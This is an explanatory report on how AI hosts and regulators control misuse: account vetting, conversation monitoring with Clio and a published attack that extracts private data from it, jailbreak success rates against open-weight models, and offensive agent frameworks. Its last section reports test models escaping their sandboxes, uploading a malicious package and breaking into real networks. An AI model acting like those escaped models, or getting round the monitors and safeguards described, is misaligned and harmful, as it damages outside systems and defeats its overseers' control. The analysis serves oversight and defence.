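Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government apply bank-style rules to cloud computing. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify any customer using more than a set amount, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim wanted early warning of powerful new models and a way to close gaps in export controls. They also argued that a government can control rented computing more precisely than chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

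The proposed scheme would cover the few customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model. It would not help with a thief who needs only a few answers from a finished model, because that use would never reach the scheme's computing threshold. Account rules for hosted models have to cover a vast number of small users, and checking each one as thoroughly as a bank checks its customers would cost far more in total.

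US banks have specific legal duties to verify customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions to a government agency. AI companies mostly lack such duties for their accounts. Anthropic gives legal obligations as one reason for its identity checks, and it promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but Anthropic and OpenAI largely write their own vetting standards.

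Bank examiners also inspect whether a bank follows its procedures, and regulators can fine it if it doesn't. But nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI routinely checks how well either company vets applicants, or whether it treats similar applicants alike.

The last is a way to complain. In the UK, for example, a customer whose bank closes their account can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent of the bank and can order compensation. The Russian citizen in New Zealand could only appeal to the company that had banned him or go to court.

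Banking is an imperfect model, though. The law often forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so they too may lose an account without learning why. Banks also sometimes drop whole groups of customers because investigating each customer costs more than their business is worth. If a government made AI companies liable for admitting the wrong people and gave rejected applicants no way to complain, the companies would have the same reason to turn away anyone who looked difficult to investigate.

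### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not say under their own names, and an identity check can attach a name to those conversations. When Anthropic announced its checks, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would store their data or use it for other purposes. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that the law in some places, such as Illinois, treats face scans as sensitive biometric information, and that users must trust Persona as well as Anthropic.

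Anthropic replies that it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Users have no way to verify that Anthropic keeps these promises.

The age check protects privacy better, because Yoti deletes the images once it has a result and Anthropic never receives them. An identity check could work the same way, but nobody could re-examine the document if a user appealed, and it would be harder to recognise a banned person who returned under a new account.

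In July 2026, Anthropic required members of its Cyber Verification Program, who get looser safeguards, to let it retain their data. A security firm therefore had to choose between those safeguards and zero data retention. The requirement makes sense because a host that relaxes its filters has more reason to keep records. The same reasoning suggests asking for little or no identification for ordinary uses. Anthropic says that it asks for verification only in a few situations, but one of them, "routine platform integrity checks", could cover almost any account.

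### The exclusion objection

Trusted access can also shut out people who would use the models well. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, and notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019. But RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if a company puts them in the wrong one. A US order on foreign nationals showed in June 2026 that some countries cannot count on access, and RUSI expects such countries to turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

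Within a supported country, people without an institution behind them are the most likely to go without access. A self-employed tester cannot apply for Daybreak Red. If AppSec Santa's inference is right, a capable newcomer with no publications would also struggle to enter Anthropic's programme, which would make it harder to do the work that leads to publications.

The companies have made efforts to widen access. Anthropic roughly quadrupled Glasswing's membership within two months, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* page offers subsidies to critical infrastructure organisations, charities and maintainers of open-source software. These subsidies help applicants who cannot afford access, but not those whom OpenAI refuses to approve.

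Publishing exact criteria would address part of RUSI's complaint, but the thief would then know what to put in an application. Detailed reasons for a ban would also help a dishonest user avoid detection next time. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and overturn bad decisions without the company having to reveal its methods to the applicant.

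## Monitoring use across conversations and inside applications

Much of the evidence of what an account did, which reviewers need when a ban is disputed, comes from monitoring. Monitoring means looking for patterns across requests, accounts and time. A safeguard classifier assesses one exchange and can stop it immediately. Monitoring often happens too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can reveal misuse that nobody could recognise from a single exchange.

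*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Anthropic in which many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated because the requests were so similar. They concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts and removed them.

### What the host and the application developer can see

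A host can compare the text and accounts of requests from every application and customer on its servers, so it may notice a hundred accounts sending the same unusual prompt. It usually cannot see what people do with the answers.

An application developer sees fewer people but can know more about each of them. Its product may hold a user's past projects, the reason for the current task, the data the user has connected and the result of each command. Suppose the security firm from the earlier example connects its coding application to its list of contracts. The application can then check whether a server's owner has agreed to a test. If someone steals the tester's login and starts copying files from a server that isn't on the list, the application developer can detect the mismatch. The host might notice a change in how the account is used, but it doesn't have the list of contracts.

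Neither view covers a whole operation if the people behind it use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that people may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

The records may also be missing. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that organisations routinely deploy language models without a traceable record of how they produced a given output. According to Ansari, Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but customers have to switch on logging for access to data. A customer can also have Google log its requests to another developer's model and the model's answers, but only if it sends the requests to a server address tied to one region. Google writes those logs to a database table that the customer owns.

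### From a log to a response

Monitoring usually involves five steps:

1. **Logging.** The host or application developer stores requests, answers and actions with the account and the time.
2. **Automated flagging.** A classifier or a simple rule picks out records that may show misuse.
3. **Grouping.** Software or an investigator links related records, for example through shared wording, payment details or network addresses.
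4. **Human review.** Someone with permission reads the records and decides what probably happened.
5. **Response.** The company warns, limits or bans the account, repairs a safeguard, or tells victims, other companies or the authorities.

Conversations can be grouped before any are flagged. This happened in the keyword case because no single conversation was worth flagging. OpenAI (2025) similarly says that it studies "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

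Grouping related activity is harder when criminals use an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that broke into companies and stole keys to their AI services. The group used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and anyone who looked up the key's owner during that time would have found a victim rather than the attackers.

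### Clio: grouping conversations without reading them all

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in more conversations than its staff could read, while showing them as little private information as possible. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
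3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description.
4. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts then browse the groups. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. They estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

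Anthropic uses a less private version of Clio for safety investigations. This version drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Designated staff may also read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic's promise on a help page that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations refers to its use for research.

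Clio can also find faults in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on résumés, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

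Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. Its descriptions can also be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat its results as leads, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

### Attacks on private summaries

Clio relies on a series of imperfect filters to protect privacy, and a determined attacker may get past all of them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of the system, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public collection. The attacker added conversations designed to make the system reveal someone else's details.

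An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. That share fell as the number of conversations grew. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and restrictions on who could use Clio. In August 2026 it renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and described a trial in which outside researchers had used it for their own studies. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Auditors hired for the trial could not identify any users.

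Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. They concede that an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations on the real service. But Anthropic has accused three laboratories of holding 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts, which suggests that a well-funded group could plant that many.

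*Urania* (2025) describes a system that replaces some of this trust in filters with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee limits how much one record, such as a conversation, can change the chance of any published result:

chance of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it

The analyst chooses ε, which limits how much including one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. The limit holds whatever the other records contain, so planting conversations does not defeat it. The system enforces the limit by adding random noise, which can hide small groups.

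Google researchers have used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) analyses how people use Google's image generator, and the researchers did not view individual images or conversations. It also reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a system without the guarantee.

Differential privacy suits research better than enforcement. It limits how much one person's records can affect the output, so an investigator cannot use the output to find that person. A company that wants to ban offenders therefore needs a second, less private system.

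### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Monitoring has the same problem with rare misuse as safeguard classifiers: most alarms are false. Suppose a host handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true alarms = 0.9 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in 100 alarms is true. If each conversation came from a different account and the host banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban about 111 innocent users for each malicious one. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 innocent conversations.

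The host can instead send the flagged conversations to a second review. If that review keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. The two stages together miss 19 of the 100 malicious conversations. An automatic ban would still affect more innocent users than malicious ones, but a person can reasonably investigate about 181 cases.

The second review also determines how many staff the host needs. If people check all 10,090 original alarms at five minutes each, they need about 840 hours. If a slower, more accurate model does the second review, people can spend half an hour on each of the 181 remaining cases and finish in about 90 hours.

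This result depends on the two reviews making different mistakes. If both mistake ordinary security work for an attack, the second will pass on far more than 1% of the first review's false alarms. If it passes on 10%, staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the same 81 true alarms.

Grouping conversations by account can help much more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and all the malicious ones come from five of these accounts. If the host investigates only accounts with at least three flagged conversations, it will almost certainly catch all five. If false alarms occur at random, an honest account has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching three, so the host should expect fewer than one false case among the 500,000 accounts.

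In practice, some users trigger more false alarms than others. A professional security tester may trigger the detector every day, and a rule that counts flags would single that person out. A careful attacker can also avoid the rule by holding each conversation from a different account, using 100 accounts for 100 conversations. The host then has to link the accounts through other evidence, such as wording or payment details.

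### Two influence campaigns in OpenAI's logs

In October 2026, OpenAI announced it had banned accounts linked to two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* discusses the operators' internal reports and the effects of their work, which require different kinds of evidence.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, used virtual private networks (VPNs) to disguise their location.

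The most revealing records were reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write to their superiors, in which they discussed pay, hiring and dismissals. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, OpenAI concluded from these reports that the Russians probably controlled the centre and were not merely employees or observers. The evidence also suggested that the centre's local staff did not know whom they worked for.

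OpenAI could read the operators' claims of success in these reports, but it needed outside evidence to judge them. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. A Polish report about it then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters. In other cases, OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had not caused.

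Outside evidence also showed that some of the fakes had spread. In a fake recording that circulated in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government denied it. OpenAI's logs could contain the script for a recording, but not the public's reaction to it.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, along with social media comments that attracted little attention. It could not identify who was responsible, though it thought the activity resembled a commercial firm's work for a client.

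OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact at 5 out of 6 and the Iranian campaign's at 4. Both ratings depend heavily on what happened outside ChatGPT. The Russian case was unusually easy to reconstruct because the operators had given ChatGPT their internal reports. A group that used ChatGPT only to translate finished articles would leave much less evidence of who was in charge.

### Monitoring agents

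An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through tools, for example by running commands or sending emails. To monitor one, a company needs a record of its actions as well as its text. Three kinds of record matter most:

| Record | What it contains | Who usually holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Each tool call, its details, its result and the time | Application developer or professional customer; the host has only what the application sends back | Whoever runs the application can switch it off or alter it |
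| Agent identifier | A label linking actions to one agent and to whoever is responsible for it | Whoever issues the label, and any outside service to which the agent shows it | An agent can withhold it or use a stolen one |
| Approval record | The proposed action, who approved it and when | Application developer or professional customer | The approver may not understand the action or may share the user's bad intentions |

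The owner of the server that the tester and the thief want to enter has another record, of the traffic reaching that server. If agents carried reliable identifiers, the owner could ask the security firm whether an agent belonged to the firm. Without an identifier, the owner may have only a network address, which could belong to a rented computer.

Ansari found that two of the companies studied already sign records of tool calls. As with signed reasoning, the provider can detect changes to the record, but an outsider cannot yet verify what the agent did.

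Proving who gave an agent its instructions is harder, because one agent may pass part of a task to another, which passes it to a third. Ansari considered a mechanism for verifying these chains of delegation but left it out of the taxonomy for lack of evidence. For now, an investigator has to reconstruct the chain from the records of each application involved.

Approval steps can stop a harmful action before it happens, but a person cannot pay close attention to hundreds of tool calls. At ten seconds each, 300 approvals take 50 minutes, and the person will probably start approving them without reading. Applications therefore do better to ask only about actions that are risky or hard to undo. User approval mainly protects against the agent's mistakes. A user who is using the agent to steal will approve the theft, so preventing it requires approval from somebody else, such as the security firm's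 manager.

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that writers who call for human oversight often do not specify who reviews a decision, what evidence they review, or what power they have to overrule it. They also concluded that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring how well they worked. Application developers therefore have little published evidence on which actions need approval or how often reviewers will catch a bad one.

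The figures on how fast agents can do damage are better. Anthropic reports that criminals whose AI agents did nearly all the work took more than 2,100 sets of account sign-in tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A weekly log review would reveal such attacks too late to prevent them.

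Malicious users can also build their own applications. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group controlled the application and its logs, so only the host and the victims had records that investigators could use.

Even the host's records were not enough on their own. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. In another case, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control car chargers in customers' homes. A host can read such a claim in its logs, but the energy company is better able to check it.

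### How long to keep the records

Hosts must keep conversations for some time if they want to compare them. The periods vary by company and model:

| Host | Standard period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer platform | 30 days for abuse monitoring | With approval, a customer can have its content left out of these logs or choose zero data retention |
| Google Cloud | 90 days for standard abuse monitoring | 60 days under a separate arrangement for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable |
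| Amazon Bedrock, for Claude Fable 5 and its successors | Up to 30 days | Customers that forbid retention need an exemption to use these models |

The OpenAI and Google figures come from company documents Ansari saved in May 2026. The most capable models do not always have the longest retention period, since Google keeps their records for less than its standard 90 days. The change is bigger for Amazon customers who previously had nothing stored.

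Under a zero data retention agreement, a host can still run a classifier while it handles a request, but it cannot compare the request with earlier ones or have a person read it later. Anthropic also excludes trusted organisations with these agreements from Clio, its tool for analysing use across conversations, even in safety investigations. Any logs the customer keeps then become the main record of its use.

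The best argument for keeping records is that some serious misuse becomes visible only over time. The stolen key was in use for three weeks, and the Iranian campaign's known articles span about 15 months. A host that keeps records for only 30 days would hold just the last month of such a campaign. Reviewers can also use records to overturn mistaken bans on honest users. The case for keeping records is strongest for the most capable models, where missing one malicious user could do the most harm.

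The best argument against retention is that it puts almost everyone at risk to catch very few offenders. In the earlier example, the host would store 10 million conversations to find 81 malicious ones. Hackers can steal stored conversations, courts can order companies to hand them over, and employees can misuse them. Lawyers and doctors may have a duty not to let anyone else hold their clients' or patients' information. People who expect a stranger to read their questions may stop asking about illness, abuse or politics. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

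A host can reduce the conflict by storing less, but it loses some evidence. A host that kept only account names, times and token counts might spot automated use, but it would not have seen the Russian operators discussing pay. If it kept only flagged conversations, it would have missed the harmless-looking keyword requests. It could also leave the full logs with the customer, which works for a hospital that wants to catch misuse by its staff but not when the customer is the offender.

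Zero data retention is therefore easiest to justify for an organisation that the host has vetted and that keeps and reviews its own logs, and hardest for an unknown customer with access to dangerous capabilities. For ordinary users, keeping data for a short fixed period and letting people read it only after a specific warning sign would preserve much of the evidence while limiting how much a thief or a curious employee could read.

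## Uses that hosted controls do not reach

Classifiers, quotas, identity checks and retention periods for conversations all depend on a party that runs the servers, is separate from the user and is willing to apply the rules. No such party exists when someone runs a downloaded model privately, when the host itself breaks the rules, or when a developer uses its own model internally.

### The thief downloads a model

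If the thief from the earlier example switches from hosted models to running an open-weight model at home, the request still goes through some of the same steps, but the thief now controls nearly all of them.

| Step at a host | On the thief's own machine |
|---|---|
| Authentication and identity checks | None, since the thief needs no account |
| Regional routing | None |
| Rate limit | Only the speed of the hardware |
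| Input and output checks | None, unless the thief installs them |
| Inference | Refusals and knowledge gaps in the weights still apply |
| Tool permissions and sandbox | Whatever the thief chooses |
| Record | Whatever the thief keeps |
| Suspension | Nobody can suspend the thief |

A stolen model's refusals and knowledge gaps are the only controls that the thief does not set. Further training can weaken both, though the thief may not need it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build working attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers around Claude, which a downloaded copy would not have, and the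 researchers published the work through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop attacks.

Many people who use open-weight models still pay a host to run them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Fireworks could apply the same kinds of checks as Anthropic or OpenAI, but a customer it turned away could take the same model to another host or run it privately.

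### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Hosted controls could still prevent the worst misuse if the models beyond their reach were much weaker. Researchers usually express this difference in capability as a lag, the time between a hosted model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag in hacking, using short tasks and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores. The newest hacking result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs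 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with one that Anthropic released in June.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
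| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Benchmark scores | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Benchmark scores | 177 days |
| AISI, 8 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

AISI's July range for the gap was lower than the six to ten months it gave for most of 2025. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held since July, while openly available models had become better at hacking.

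It is unclear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other work. Epoch's figures suggest that they are. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, lagged less in hacking, where it matched a hosted model from February, than in general ability, where it matched one from December. Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

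Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so withholding a capability from the public mainly delays public access to it. Anthropic used that delay to give the members of Project Glasswing a head start. Five months after the project began, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived.

The next lag may already have started. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two AI models had solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete it. If the lag stays between four and seven months, a model that can will become available to download between about April and July 2027.

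### Cheap models in real attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct a model through an attack and were originally designed for authorised security testing. The NCSC named Artex as the main one. Artex was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

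The NCSC said that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who runs an open model privately avoids the host, but resold access still goes through a host, which can at least check the text.

The attackers need little skill. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying which services to attack or how to look for them. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a system passed commands to its database. Loui said that many attackers use older models with weak safeguards, and that if a model refuses, they can start a new session.

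The NCSC nevertheless found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than a person. They also generated so much traffic that defenders could easily detect them, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. The NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

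That conclusion concerns what defenders could do, and many organisations have not done it. The NCSC itself noted that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Organisations that used to get away with poor security may no longer be able to.

Good practice at the target would not stop some other attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw and built an attack that could read files on a person's computer when they loaded a web page. It succeeded against six releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Users had no update to install yet, but Mozilla could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix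 and delivering it.

### Whether cost keeps serious misuse on large hosts

Toby Ord points out that anyone holding open weights must still pay to run them, which is somewhat reassuring. The most demanding uses require long reasoning and many attempts, which suit companies with thousands of chips. If those uses stay on large hosts, the hosts' controls will cover the cases that matter most. The largest open-weight models also need more hardware than most people own, so an attacker may have to rent servers and leave a billing record.

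The Firefox result weakens this argument. Many criminals can afford $1,000, and they would pay it only once per attack, however many people they target. If 10,000 people loaded the malicious page before the update arrived, developing the attack would have cost ten cents per victim. A $1,000 computing order also wouldn't stand out among a cloud company's ordinary business.

Costs are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate was that the cost of running a set of benchmarks at a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 73 each year. If hacking followed the same trend, an attack that costs $100,000 to develop now would cost about $1,400 a year later. That rate may not carry over from benchmarks to real attacks, but other evidence also suggests that capable models are becoming cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for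 a consumer graphics chip match the leading models within a year or less. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that companies' guardrails will not work in the long term because people will have small, cheap models on their own computers.

A narrower version of the argument holds up. At any given time, the most capable uses will probably run on large hosts, which have the best models and the most chips. But the damage an attacker can do to a hospital depends on the attacker's model and the hospital's defences, even if a better model exists elsewhere. High costs delay misuse outside large hosts, probably by months rather than years for tasks like the Firefox attack.

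### What still constrains a private user

The developer's most important remaining choice is whether to publish the weights, and people in the industry disagree about how to make it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, arguing that a system which stops one attack can help fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The NCSC's findings support the critic in the short term, because so many organisations still have old weaknesses to fix. Over a longer period, open weights may be the only way for defenders who cannot get into a trusted-access programme to obtain a capable model.

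If a developer does publish a model, it can first filter dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Filtering is less promising for hacking than for biological weapons, because much of the knowledge used in hacking is also ordinary programming knowledge.

The server's owner can still close unused connections, install updates quickly and watch for unusual traffic, whatever software the thief uses. Breaking in is still a crime, but police have to find the thief first. Johnson reports that attackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes it harder to link an attack to a known group.

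Private use also limits what the public knows about misuse. Anthropic can report only on misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Hosts' reports therefore probably understate what such attackers do.

### A host that will not cooperate

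Even when a model has a host, the host may undermine the controls. It might run an altered model under the original name, switch off its filters for a favoured customer, or belong to a government that rejects the rules. Ansari examined how the twenty inference-time mechanisms would perform against such hosts.

The analysis distinguishes four roles: the developer, the organisation that serves or integrates the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Each can have low, medium or high resources, where high means roughly those of a state, which gives 12 combinations. Ansari rated every mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable for each combination, making 240 ratings.

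| Opponent's resources | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against a host |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (state level) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The mechanisms work best against users with few resources because companies designed many of them to stop such users. These users cannot switch off the host's filter or raise their own quotas. Users with more resources can develop better jailbreaks, so the mechanisms are less effective against them.

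A host can disable many of the mechanisms. Ansari rates only attestation and signed tool calls as adequate against a host with medium resources. Both rely on cryptographic signatures, which such a host could not easily forge.

A state can run the model on its own servers, outside the platforms whose logs, filters and quotas a regulator might rely on. Ansari therefore rates 17 mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level host and three as partial. The three are attestation and signed tool calls, which a state might defeat by compromising the companies' signing keys, and rate limiting. Ansari counts rate limiting as partial because even a host with its own servers must cross a platform's boundary to reach commercial scale. That reason is unconvincing for a state that wants the model for its own use, since it does not need to sell anything through a platform.

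The counts are Ansari's judgements alone. An engineer who checked some of the work rated how ready seven mechanisms were, but did not rate them against these opponents. Some of Ansari's conventions also favour the mechanisms. Where companies' designs differ, Ansari usually rates the most protective one, since a regulator could require it. Ansari also rates attestation as if hosts already offered it through their model services, though none of the four companies studied did.

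Ansari is deliberately stricter about people who fine-tune a model and gives no credit for controls outside the model, such as a separate classifier, that would survive fine-tuning. One rating in this group looks too generous. Ansari considers safety test reports adequate for detecting an altered model, even when a state has altered it, because its abilities would differ from the original's. But whoever altered the model could skip the test or submit the original, and Ansari marks the rating for reconsideration.

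Some models run without a single host that a regulator could ask to cooperate. Networks such as Petals split one request among many people's computers, possibly in several countries. No operator holds the whole request, so a rule that applies in only one country may cover only part of the work. A regulator could at least monitor the network, which it could not do with a model on a private machine.

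### Controls on the hardware

If a host won't cooperate, a regulator can turn to whoever supplies the host's computers. Ansari assessed this kind of control in the earlier study of hardware. Cloud companies already record the type of chip a customer rents, the hours of use and the power drawn, so a regulator could ask for those records now. The records do not cover machines that the customer owns, and a customer can spread its work among several suppliers.

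Software can also use data on power consumption and network traffic to infer what a customer's machines are doing. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But detecting training does not reveal what a finished model is answering, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

A more ambitious proposal is to build tamper-resistant meters into the chips to count their operations. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging and people can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, the meters would therefore be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. They would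 measure how much computing a host did, but not what the requests contained.

These controls work better against a state running a model for millions of people than against a thief making a few hundred requests. The people a state targets also have to rely on their own security, because prosecutors can rarely arrest another government's hackers.

### Developers testing their own models

Developers run their own models long before customers do, often to test how dangerous they are. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

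In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases that it disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

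Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) and CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The OpenAI case was technically more advanced. According to the consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), OpenAI's model found new vulnerabilities, left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network.

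Customer-account rules could not have prevented any of this. The testers did not need to apply for access, and they would have passed an identity check. They also had a legitimate purpose, which was to measure a danger by testing how well the model could hack. A classifier that blocks hacking would have defeated that purpose. The company could stop a test once it noticed a problem, but it had no outside customer to investigate or suspend.

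The control that failed in Anthropic's cases was the isolation of the test environment. A sandbox with no route to the internet would have contained the models whether or not they acted as if the environment were simulated, and an alarm on outgoing connections could have exposed the mistake early. Application developers use the same measures, but here the model developer has to impose them on its own staff. Training can also help, for example by teaching a model to stop when it finds signs that a supposed simulation is real. Because these incidents involved neither a customer nor a public release, rules that apply to the company as a whole are best placed to require such precautions.

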